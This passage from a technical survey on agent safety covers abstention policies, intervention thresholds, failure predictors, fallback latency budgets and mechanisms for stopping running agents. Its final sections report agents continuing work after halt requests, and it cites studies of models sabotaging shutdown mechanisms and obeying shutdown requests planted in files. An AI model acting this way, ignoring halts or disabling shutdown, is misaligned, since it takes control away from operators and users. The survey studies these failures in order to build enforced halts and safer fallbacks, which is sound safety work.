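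On a scale from 0 to 3, the strictest prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that merely permitted quitting raised safety by 0.17. The effects varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o gained 0.97 in safety but lost 0.31 in helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strictest prompt, and its safety score fell slightly.

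The small loss of helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks because the baseline agents had little helpfulness to lose. They averaged about 1 out of 3, which the scoring guide defines as a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. The safety scale also gives full marks to any agent that takes no risky action, including one that quits immediately. All 144 tasks were risky, so the experiment could not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

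*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested agents on both hazardous and safe tasks. Its 120 hazardous scenarios covered personnel management and server administration, and each had missing information, a state the agent could not confirm, or a missing approval. Another 24 scenarios supplied whatever was missing, so the correct action was to proceed. The researchers tested seven models with no abstention policy, with a cautious prompt, and with a runtime check in the harness. Before each tool call, the runtime check looked for required fields, tried to confirm the current state, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had authorised the action.

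The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped or paused, and the second is the share of safe scenarios it completed.

| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
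| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The cautious prompt cut the number of authorised tasks GPT-4o completed from 19 of 24 to one. The model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same prompt improved GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, so a team cannot assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

The runtime check did better than the prompt on hazardous scenarios for all seven models and on safe scenarios for all but Llama 3.1 8B, which completed 92% of the safe tasks with no policy, 83% with the prompt and 75% with the check. Each safe task accounts for about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-4o's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

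A designer with access to a model's internal state can also use it to decide when the model should abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit*, a small "confidence meter" uses that state to estimate the chance of a correct answer at each step of the model's reasoning, and the model quits when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. On the hardest mathematics problems, this nearly doubled accuracy among the answers the model gave. The designer still has to choose the threshold, which should depend on how reliable the estimate is and what happens after the model quits.

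### The threshold for intervening

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a simple condition for when an intervention is worthwhile. Run the same N tasks twice, once with the trigger off and once with it on. Three quantities then describe the result:

- p, the failure rate, is the share of tasks that fail with the trigger off.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that succeed with the trigger on.
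- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the original successes that fail with the trigger on.

The trigger rescues N × p × r tasks and ruins N × (1 − p) × d. Dividing the difference by N gives the change in the success rate:

change = pr − (1 − p)d

Intervening helps only if pr > (1 − p)d. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pr > d − pd, and moving pd to the left gives p(r + d) > d. The condition is therefore:

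p > d / (r + d)

If r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so an agent that fails on 20% of its tasks is below it. In 1,000 tasks, the trigger rescues 60 of the 200 failures but ruins 80 of the 800 successes, a net loss of 20 tasks, or 2 percentage points. The losses outnumber the rescues because there are four times as many successes as failures, and a failure is only three times as likely to be rescued as a success is to be ruined.

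Both r and d depend on how often the alarm fires and what the response does. If the alarm fires in 60% of failing runs and the response rescues half of them, r = 0.3. If it also fires in 20% of successful runs and the response ruins half of those, d = 0.1. A gentler response that ruined only a quarter would reduce d to 0.05 and the threshold to about 0.14. The same alarm would then gain 2 points instead of losing 2, so a designer whose alarm performs poorly should examine the response before looking for a better detector.

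The formula gives failures and ruined successes equal weight, which is rarely right when failures cause harm. If preventing a failure is worth G and ruining a success loses L, the trigger is worth having when prG > (1 − p)dL. Suppose each failure in the example is five times as bad as a ruined success. The 60 rescues are then worth 300 units against a loss of 80, so the trigger is worth having even though fewer tasks succeed. That trade could be reasonable for a bank trying to prevent fraud, but not for a company whose agent answers trivia questions.

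### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested the condition with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's run and predicts whether it will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

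On 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and 35–38% with it, depending on the type of intervention. On the same questions, the critic lowered the success rate by at most about 4 percentage points with GLM-4.7 and by 2 to 7 with Qwen-3-8B.

Every ruined run the researchers traced went wrong after an intervention in the opening steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo", but after three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the romanised word. The MiniMax agent often used up its steps reconsidering, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

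A comparison using Qwen-3-8B suggests that the critic's accuracy contributed little. The agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the harness intervened just as often but at random. When the harness intervened only after the fifth step, the success rate was 53%. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 points across the three models.

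The same critic helped slightly where most runs failed. In a simulated household-robot benchmark, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B had a failure rate of 89%, with r of about 0.12 and d of about 0.56. These values put the threshold at about 82%, below the failure rate, so the condition correctly predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Waiting until later in the run removed the benefit, so avoiding early interventions is a poor general rule. It would also be dangerous for an agent whose first action might be a bank transfer.

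The measured success rates are stronger evidence than the explanation for them. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the MiniMax collapse to 7.3 disrupted tasks for every recovered one, but their counts for that model are 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. The recovery and disruption rates computed from those counts, r = 0.12 and d = 0.35, predict a loss of about 18 points on the question-answering benchmark, but the actual loss was at least 25. The condition is simple algebra and does not depend on these figures, which a designer should not use for another agent.

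### What an alarm has learned to detect

A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard rather than which runs are failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's overall failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

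In comparisons limited to runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Stopping runs early to save computation became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. A weaker monitor might be good enough to prevent an expensive accident, but one that is close to guessing about the current run provides little reason to interrupt it.

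The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes tasks that most models fail, models that fail many tasks, and single attempts that failed by chance. A hard task is a reason to stop or ask a person, while a weak model may justify switching to a stronger one. Retrying makes sense mainly after an unlucky attempt.

In runs by seven models on a standard set of software problems, predictors that used the agent's actions to detect failure had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how often other models failed each problem reached 0.92, and adding the predictors to information about the problem and the model brought no measurable improvement. The predictors therefore mostly flagged hard problems and weak models, where a retry rarely helps. This is a reason to make part of the decision before the run starts.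 If a task type has a long record of failure, the harness can require approval or send the task to a person before the agent has changed anything.

### Setting and checking a trigger

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a trigger on. The tasks should come from the agent's intended work and include many ordinary ones, because a pilot of risky cases cannot reveal false triggers. Each task runs with the trigger off and with it on, under the same conditions and with any irreversible actions simulated. The designer then calculates p, r and d, and compares p with the threshold.

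A pilot this small can reveal a disastrous trigger, but it can't reliably show whether to use one when p is close to the threshold. At the rates in the worked example, 50 tasks would include ten failures, of which the trigger rescues three, and 40 successes, of which it ruins four. If chance produced four rescues and three ruined tasks instead, the estimated threshold would fall from 25% to about 16%, and the decision would reverse. The household-robot pilot had only about five successes in each run of its 50 tasks, so its estimate of d was also unreliable. For this reason, the researchers advise switching the trigger on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

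Agents also succeed and fail by chance. Shi and Assunção examined repeated runs and found that 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts at the same problem by the same model. Some of the rescues and disruptions seen in a pilot are therefore due to luck. Running every task twice with the trigger off shows how many outcomes change by chance. These changes tend to cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate r and d, so a threshold calculated from them may be wrong for work with a different failure rate.

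Evaluators should count late abstentions separately. For each task that the agent should abandon, they can record the step at which the evidence became available, the step at which the agent stopped, and any irreversible action in between. Suppose an agent abstains in 85 of 100 such tasks, but in ten of those it has already sent a payment. An abstention rate of 85% would count those ten as successes even though the agent stopped too late. The delay before the evidence appears is a separate problem and belongs in the time budget.

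Finally, an agent that abstains has to tell someone. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent held back from the critical action but neither said it was declining nor asked for clarification. A user might assume the task had succeeded, and an operator could not tell the pause from a crash.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording the time, the blocked tool, the condition that was not met, the user's message, what the agent did next and how that turned out. The harness should write this record, since the model may stop without explanation. During the pilot, a reviewer can trace several abstentions from the harness to the person who received them and check that this person had the authority to approve the action, supply the missing information or cancel the task.

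## Budgeting time when the fallback's speed and effect vary

A fallback can finish too late even when its trigger fires at the right moment. All four times in the condition t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm) can vary between uses, so a design can meet the condition on average and still violate it regularly.

### Why averages mislead

A fallback that takes 3 seconds in 95% of uses and 30 seconds in the other 5% has a mean of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.35 seconds. That is well under a 10-second limit, yet the fallback misses the limit in one use out of twenty. Cutting the fast uses from 3 seconds to 1 would lower the mean to 2.45 seconds, but the fallback would miss the limit just as often.

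A high percentile is a better guide. The 99th percentile, the time that 99% of uses do not exceed, is 30 seconds here. The choice of percentile matters, since the 95th percentile of the same fallback is 3 seconds, which doesn't reveal the slow uses.

The fallback may also be slow more often in the conditions that call for it. Suppose a team runs it 1,000 times and 50 runs exceed the time limit. If 80 of the 1,000 runs took place during network outages, and 40 of those 80 were slow, the fallback misses its limit in 5% of all runs but in half of the runs during outages. A team that built the fallback for outages needs the rate during outages.

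The time limit for the fallback also varies. A car has less time at higher speed, and an agent has less time if its next step is a payment than if it is a search.

### The cost of ignoring a delay

Researchers who study self-adaptive software have worked on this problem since at least 2014. Such software changes its own configuration as it runs, for example by starting a spare server when traffic rises. Each change is called a tactic, and tactic latency is the time between starting a tactic and its taking effect. Most of the test systems are websites and file downloads, not AI agents, and a late tactic costs revenue rather than injuring anyone. But their designers, like designers of AI agents, need to know whether a slow action will take effect soon enough.

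Cámara, Moreno and colleagues (2014) give a simple example in *Stochastic Game Analysis and Latency Awareness for Self-Adaptation*. If traffic will rise in 5 seconds and a new server needs 10 seconds to start, the server can't be ready in time. A planner that ignores latency will still choose a plan that relies on it being ready.

To measure the effect of this mistake, they modelled a news website as a game between the system and its environment. In each 10-second turn, the environment sets the number of requests, and the system can then add or remove a server. The system scores points for fast responses and low cost. Treating the environment as an opponent gives the worst-case score, which the system can guarantee whatever traffic arrives.

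The site could run up to four servers and started with two. The table shows results from 100-second games for a planner that accounted for the delay in starting a server and one that assumed new servers work immediately.

| Time to start a server | Score predicted when ignoring the delay | Score guaranteed when ignoring the delay | Score guaranteed when counting the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 66.0 | 48.1 | 53.8 |
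| 20 seconds | 64.3 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| 30 seconds | 64.3 | 33.3 | 45.6 |

At 30 seconds, ignoring the delay lowered the guaranteed score by 27%, and in games of 200 seconds the loss reached 35%. The planner could guarantee only about half the score it predicted. A designer who leaves out a delay therefore gets a worse plan and an overly optimistic forecast of how well it will work.

A further experiment added a quick tactic, serving text-only pages. This helped the planner that counted latency, which used the tactic more as servers became slower to start. It made no difference to the other planner, which always chose a new server because it modeled servers as starting instantly. Adding a fast fallback therefore doesn't help if the rule for choosing between fallbacks leaves out their speed.

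When a tactic's delay is longer than the interval between decisions, software that checks only the current state detects no improvement and starts the same tactic again. An agent's harness could similarly send repeated requests to revoke a password while the first is still taking effect. Cámara and colleagues avoid this repetition by recording which tactics have started but not finished.

The gains were smaller in ordinary conditions than in the worst case. Across 1,000 simulated runs per setting, accounting for latency raised the average score by 6–7% with a one-turn delay and by about 10% with a delay of two or three turns. In some runs it lowered the score, by as much as 27%. The response-time formula ignored queues left over from earlier traffic bursts, so the latency-aware planner sometimes added too few servers. Both planners also had perfect traffic forecasts, which no real system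 has.

*Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty* (Moreno, Cámara and colleagues, 2015) replaces the perfect forecast with an uncertain one. Every 60 seconds, the planner builds a small tree of possible future traffic levels. A probabilistic model checker, a program that searches every course of events a model allows, then finds the tactics with the highest expected score over the next several minutes. The planner starts only the tactics due immediately before planning again. It can also pair a slow tactic with a fast one, for example by cutting optional page content while a new server starts.

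The researchers tested the planner on RUBiS, a benchmark auction website, using traffic recorded from the 1998 World Cup website. Servers took between 60 and 240 seconds to start. The baseline planner looked one minute ahead and ignored this delay. Its share of late responses rose as the delay increased, while the new planner's stayed very low. The researchers ran each planner only once at each delay. The new planner also looked further ahead than the baseline, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from accounting for the delay.

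Planning time also belongs in t(decide). Most decisions took less than 3 seconds, but the first in each run took nearly 5, and the plot of decision times omits it. Leaving it out is reasonable for a website that plans every minute, but a fallback may run only once after months of disuse, in which case the slow first decision is the only one.

Doing more of the work in advance can shorten this stage. Moreno's doctoral thesis, *Adaptation Timing in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017), describes one planner that is about ten times faster because it does some of its calculations beforehand, and another that chooses from a set of prepared strategies. The thesis also tests a case closer to safety engineering, in which a physical system in a hostile environment had to keep its chance of surviving a mission above a threshold. Latency-aware planning improved the results there too.

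Stevens and Bagheri (2020), in *Reducing Run-Time Adaptation Space via Analysis of Possible Utility Bounds*, reduce decision time by discarding inferior options before the planner runs. Even their small example, a messaging service with at most two publishers and two relays, has 44,880 combinations of system and environment states to consider over five steps. They describe their experiments as replicating prominent earlier studies, but the experiments test ways to reduce the computation needed for planning, so they are not an independent check on the benefit of accounting for latency.

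### When latency and cost vary

The planners of 2014 and 2015 assumed a fixed, known delay. Palmerino, Yu and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Improving the Decision-Making Process of Self-Adaptive Systems by Accounting for Tactic Volatility*. Tactic volatility is variation in a tactic's latency, cost or other attributes from one use to the next.

The data came from a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, that downloaded the same 75-megabyte file every minute from three servers around the world. A second Raspberry Pi measured the energy used. The method first uses a time-series forecast based on recent measurements to predict whether the system may soon miss a performance target. A regression model then estimates the latency and cost of each available tactic.

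The baseline predicted that each use would match the average of past uses. Across 50 trials, the new method cut the typical prediction error by 43%, from 0.0694 to 0.0396, although the baseline did slightly better in seven trials. In a separate test of the regression model, errors varied more for latency than for cost because download times had more extreme swings.

A fallback can run out of resources even when there is plenty of time. Palmerino and colleagues describe a device with 10 units of battery power and two tactics expected to use 4 and 5 units. If they actually use 6 and 7, the device can complete either one but not both. Similarly, an agent that has already used most of its budget on retries could be unable to finish a fallback that requires both a model call and a series of database checks.

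The main weakness for safety purposes is that regression predicts an average. Palmerino and colleagues considered the worst case outside the scope of their method. Without information about which uses will be slow, even an ideal predictor of this kind would give 4.35 seconds for the fallback in the earlier example. The researchers also acknowledge that their early warning ignores the tactic's own latency, so it may come too late for the tactic to finish.

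In *Addressing Tactic Volatility in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Deshpande and colleagues (2022) tried a more powerful predictor: a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps in a sequence. They used an evolutionary search to choose the network's structure. Their data were 52,106 records of tactics from a system that downloaded files from servers in the United States, Switzerland and Canada. They measured cost as processor use.

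The evolved network made the most accurate latency forecasts, with a mean squared error about 12% below that of ARIMA, the older statistical method that Palmerino and colleagues had used for time series. But when the system used the forecasts to decide whether each download was worth its predicted latency and cost, it decided correctly 88% of the time with the network and 94% with ARIMA. A forecasting error changes a decision only if it moves the predicted value across the decision threshold, so the method with the smaller average error can still lead to more wrong decisions.

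The researchers then gave the network extra information by regularly pinging the remote server and changing how often they sampled the data. The squared error fell by about half for cost but only 7% for latency, and the share of correct decisions rose to 99%. The share of wrong decisions fell from 15% to 0.5% among decisions to go ahead, but rose from 7% to 17% among decisions to hold back. Wrongly skipping a download does little harm, but wrongly holding back a fallback may be more dangerous than wrongly using it, so a designer should not rely on the overall accuracy. The total value of the correct downloads was about a tenth as large with the extra information, which suggests that the two accuracy figures cover different numbers of decisions.

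There is evidence that variation matters less than this line of work assumes. *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* (Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2017) simulated RUBiS with servers whose start times varied randomly around a mean of 60 seconds. Raising the standard deviation from 6 to 20 seconds changed the latency-aware planner's score by less than 1% on both traffic records. Tripling the mean start time lowered the score by 7% on one record and 1% on the other.

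Those scores average good and bad moments over a long run. A second test was more like an emergency, because the site started with the minimum number of servers and immediately faced steady traffic. The worst response exceeded the time limit by 0.77 seconds with the smaller variation in start times and by 3.69 seconds with the larger variation. When the mean start time was 180 seconds, the excess was only 0.67 seconds, so chance probably influenced these figures a lot. The test still shows that a system with a stable average can have a much worse single episode.

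The website and download experiments say little about variation in effect. In the models from 2014 and 2015, a server that finishes starting always adds its full capacity. A fallback can finish on time and still not work, for example if an agent's harness revokes a password but an open session stays active. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(finishes in time) × P(works, given that it finishes in time)

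If a fallback finishes in time in 95% of uses and works in 90% of those, it succeeds in 85.5% of all uses. A log that records only latency would miss about two-thirds of the failures.

Most of these studies come from two research groups, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The studies give good reasons to measure delays and include them in plans, but their percentages do not apply to AI agents.

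### Switching while recovery is still possible

In control engineering, the Simplex architecture builds the time condition into the switch between controllers. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for machines whose best controllers are too complex to verify. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor switches between them.

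The engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in that region. If it always does, the machine stays safe however bad the complex controller's commands are, so only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch need a safety proof.

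The monitor checks at intervals, and switching to the fallback takes time. If these delays total at most τ, the complex controller may stay in charge only when the machine's current state and every state it could reach within τ are in the recoverable region.

Consider a robot moving towards a wall at its top speed v, with a simple controller that brakes at a constant rate a. It travels v × τ before braking starts and v²/(2a) while braking, so its distance d from the wall must satisfy:

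d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If the engineers assume a delay of 0.1 seconds, they add 0.2 metres and set the monitor to switch 1.2 metres from the wall. Suppose the delay is sometimes 0.5 seconds. The robot then covers a metre before it starts braking, has 0.2 metres left, and hits the wall at about 1.8 metres per second. The simple controller brakes as the engineers verified, but it takes over outside the region that the proof covers.

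The engineers can fix the design by having the robot switch to the fallback 2 metres from the wall. If the robot has to work closer than that, they can keep the switch at 1.2 metres and limit its speed to about 1.4 metres per second. Both fixes require a reliable upper limit on the delay, not just an average.

An agent has no equations of motion, so designers usually can't calculate a complete recoverable region for it, but they can sometimes calculate one for a particular kind of damage. Suppose a bank lets a company cancel a payment within 60 seconds, and the company's payments agent starts sending a wrong payment every 2 seconds. The harness detects the fault and blocks the agent 25 seconds after the first wrong payment, by which time 13 have gone out. It then cancels them one at a time, oldest first.

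If each cancellation takes 1 second, the harness can cancel all 13 payments in time. If each takes 6 seconds, it reaches the last five too late. Recovery takes longer when there is more work to undo, so a fast agent can do more than its fallback can undo in time. Limiting the agent's pace prevents this. At one payment every 4 seconds, only seven would have gone out, and the harness could cancel all of them even at 6 seconds each.

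### Operating only where the fallback works

In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed a rule for remotely driven cars that applies a similar principle. It sets the limit of remote driving where the car could no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the radio link.

Other proposals restrict remote driving to roads with a good enough connection, or slow the car down when the network is weak. These measures reduce lost connections, but the connection also depends on masts and network traffic, which the vehicle's manufacturer does not control. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee the connection, so the safety case should rest on what the car can do after losing it. Measuring coverage is still useful for deciding where the service will run smoothly.

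The boundary only helps if the system detects it in time. The remote driver can then hand control back to the automated system where that system is able to drive, or the car can begin its manoeuvre while the manoeuvre is still possible. If nobody notices the boundary, the car may keep driving normally, and the missing fallback becomes apparent only when the connection fails. A system could also switch back and forth when conditions hover around a boundary, such as a 250-millisecond limit on delay. Setting a lower limit for re-entering than for leaving would reduce this switching.

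Several research groups have proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead of a remotely driven car, long enough for the car to brake if the link fails. Its length depends on delay in the same way as the robot's distance from the wall. The corridor protects against obstacles ahead, but a car following close behind may still hit the braking car.

Brettin and colleagues accept that their rule prevents unlimited use of remote driving to extend the automated system's range. They suggest that exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, need further study.

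The proposed separate system for the manoeuvre conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. A separate system would have the narrower task of stopping the car well, but it would still need to perceive its surroundings in the conditions in which the main system failed. The proposal is a conceptual argument, so it does not show that such a system can work at a construction site.

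### A time budget for an agent

For an agent, the time budget starts with a log of every use of a fallback, including drills. The harness records when the first evidence of a problem appeared, when the trigger fired, when the fallback started and when its effect was confirmed. The confirmation should come from the system the fallback was meant to change. For example, a "request accepted" reply from a password service does not show that the old password has stopped working.

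The log must also record the outcome, the cost and the conditions at the time, such as whether the network was down or the fallback was starting cold. Uses that never finished must stay in the log as misses. If 97 of 100 uses finish within 8 seconds and the other three never finish, a report that covers only completed uses will show a maximum of 8 seconds and no failures.

The team then chooses a percentile based on how often it can accept a miss. If it can accept one miss in a hundred, it uses the 99th percentile, calculated for the conditions in which the agent will need the fallback. A handful of drills are unlikely to include a delay that occurs once in a hundred uses, so a new fallback needs a generous time allowance until the team has more data.

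The safest approach is to measure the whole sequence from first evidence to confirmed effect, including any time spent waiting for a person to respond. Adding the 99th percentiles of the separate stages does not give the 99th percentile of the total. If each of three stages exceeds its limit in at most 1% of uses, the total exceeds the sum of the limits in at most 3%, whether or not the delays are related. To keep the total rate to at most 1%, the team could choose limits that each stage exceeds in no more than a third of 1% of uses.

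The margin is the time before harm minus this high percentile. As the margin shrinks, the harness can start the fallback earlier or choose a faster one. Here is how the choice might look for the payments agent, with invented times measured from when the trigger fires.

| Fallback | 99th percentile | State it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the current group, check it against the bank's records, then freeze | 90 seconds | No payment with an unknown outcome |
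| Block new payments, look up the current one, then freeze | 20 seconds | Usually no unknown payment, but a partly finished group |
| Block new payments only | 2 seconds | Possibly one unknown payment, and no protection against a rerun |

The harness should choose the fallback that leaves the best state among those that fit the remaining time. It can use the first fallback with two minutes left and should use the second with 60 seconds left, but only the third is fast enough with 10 seconds left. The harness can also combine fallbacks, as Moreno and colleagues' planner does with servers and page content. For example, the harness can block new payments immediately and then look up the current one if time allows.

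If the harness starts the fallback earlier, it acts on weaker evidence and interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. If it interrupts too many, the team can make the fallback faster or give it more time by slowing the agent down. Regularly pinging the services that the fallback uses can show that the margin is shrinking, although a service that answers a ping may still fail to carry out the fallback's request.

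Before each irreversible action, the harness should use recent latencies to check whether even the fastest fallback could contain a mistake in time, and hold the action back if it could not. For the payments agent, that could mean pausing the batch when the bank's cancellation service becomes slow, even though payments are still going through normally.

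## Stopping an agent that is already running

Every fallback in the payments agent's time budget relies on someone being able to stop the agent, through either a requested halt or an enforced one. A requested halt is a message requesting that the model stop, so it works only if the model processes the message and complies. In an enforced halt, the harness stops the agent without relying on the model.

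Operators may not know whether their stop control enforces a halt or only requests one, because the two can look the same on screen until the agent keeps working. Typing "stop" in a chat window is only a request if the word is passed to the model as another message, whereas a stop button that ends the agent's loop enforces the halt.

### Asking the model to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested both kinds. In the test of requests, an agent logged in to a server to check its health. It was limited to read-only commands, and typically checked disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes before writing a summary. After the first or second command, the test software inserted a notice saying that the operation had been halted and that the agent should issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's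 output in half of the runs, as if the server had sent it, and as a message in the conversation in the rest.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They never mentioned the 20 halt requests in the command output. They acknowledged all 20 requests in the conversation but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. Often the agent finished the job and then noted in its summary that somebody had asked it to stop. An operator who reads "I have received your request to halt" therefore still has to check whether the agent has stopped running commands.

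When Munirathinam repeated the test with halts in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. Gemini completed the health check in all ten control runs, which contained no halt, so it had not simply been finishing early.

A model that obeys a notice barring it from a system may still ignore an order to halt during a task. In a separate test, the agents saw a notice at login that barred automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11, but Gemini was the more likely of the two to halt once a task was under way. A team therefore has to test halts during a task, even if its agent reliably stays out of systems it is told not to enter.

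### Having the harness stop it

Munirathinam enforced the halt by adding a small program to the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. This stopped the agent in all 120 runs across six models. On the same task, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) when the notice was only a request. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, and the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100. In the request runs, the agents made 195 tool calls after the notice.

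The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the model cannot affect the outcome once the code ends the loop. The result shows that the code handled the ways six different models call tools, including several calls in one reply. The tools were mocks, so the test could not show whether a real server would have kept working after the loop ended.

The figures for requests are also weak evidence about today's agents. Gemini's 80% comes from 20 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 56% to 94%. The health check was short and harmless, and an agent that runs two more read-only commands before reporting the halt may be winding down rather than defying the request. Munirathinam counts both as failures to stop. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the server test.

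The scanning program looks for stop commands in tool results, so anyone who can write to a file or web page that the agent reads could stop the agent. A safer design keeps a halt flag where the agent's tools cannot reach it and lets only authorised operators set it. The harness should check the flag before every request to the model and before every tool call. If it checks only between the model's replies and a reply contains five payments, it will make all five even if an operator sets the flag after the first.

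In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues for the same independence, saying that an agent should not be able to judge whether a valid stop command applies to it or disable the mechanism that enforces the command. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying an impostor. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

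### Newer models and signed requests

Models released in 2026 are much more likely to stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut off records of agents at work partway, added a request to shut down, and recorded how a model responded. It tested seven models on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on recorded sessions with real developers. It used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

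The harness gave the model a defined way to stop, postpone or refuse, and a tool for checking whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests with plain requests and no signature check. In another test, they planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, which it was supposed to ignore. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

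| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, plain request | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

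With plain requests, the models that stopped most readily for the operator also tended to stop for an impostor. A model can't respond correctly to both if it has no way to tell them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ignored almost half of the genuine requests and obeyed none of the planted ones.

The signature check may not account for all of the improvement. The same runs also identified the trusted operator to the model and added a reminder about verification to each request, and on Terminal-Bench, models that called the request suspicious had rarely used the check. A valid signature also didn't guarantee that the agent would stop. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work as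 a reason to delay. Others treated a warning that the budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry.

In 77% of the failures with plain requests to stop, the agent continued the task without refusing, so a monitor that searches for refusals would miss these failures.

The failure rate also depended on when the request came, but the pattern differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2 they peaked at 4.5% around the middle, and Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end. A team that tested Qwen only near the end of a task would badly underestimate how often it fails.

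Biyani and colleagues measured the model's decision to stop and did not test a complete shutdown. On the two benchmarks, the software blocked every command the model proposed, so nothing could have kept running after the model agreed to stop. The benchmark records also looked like tests. When two other language models judged whether each record came from an evaluation, the benchmark records got average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the developer sessions. Agents may behave better when they recognise a test, so the measured failure rates could be too low. The tests also cannot detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send a stop request.

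### Interrupting an agent to change its task

Often a user wants the agent to do something different rather than stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test built from 165 web tasks on a forum, a coding site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. It uses three kinds of interruption. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a mistake, and a retraction removes a requirement. By default, the interruption comes after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an earlier, uninterrupted run.

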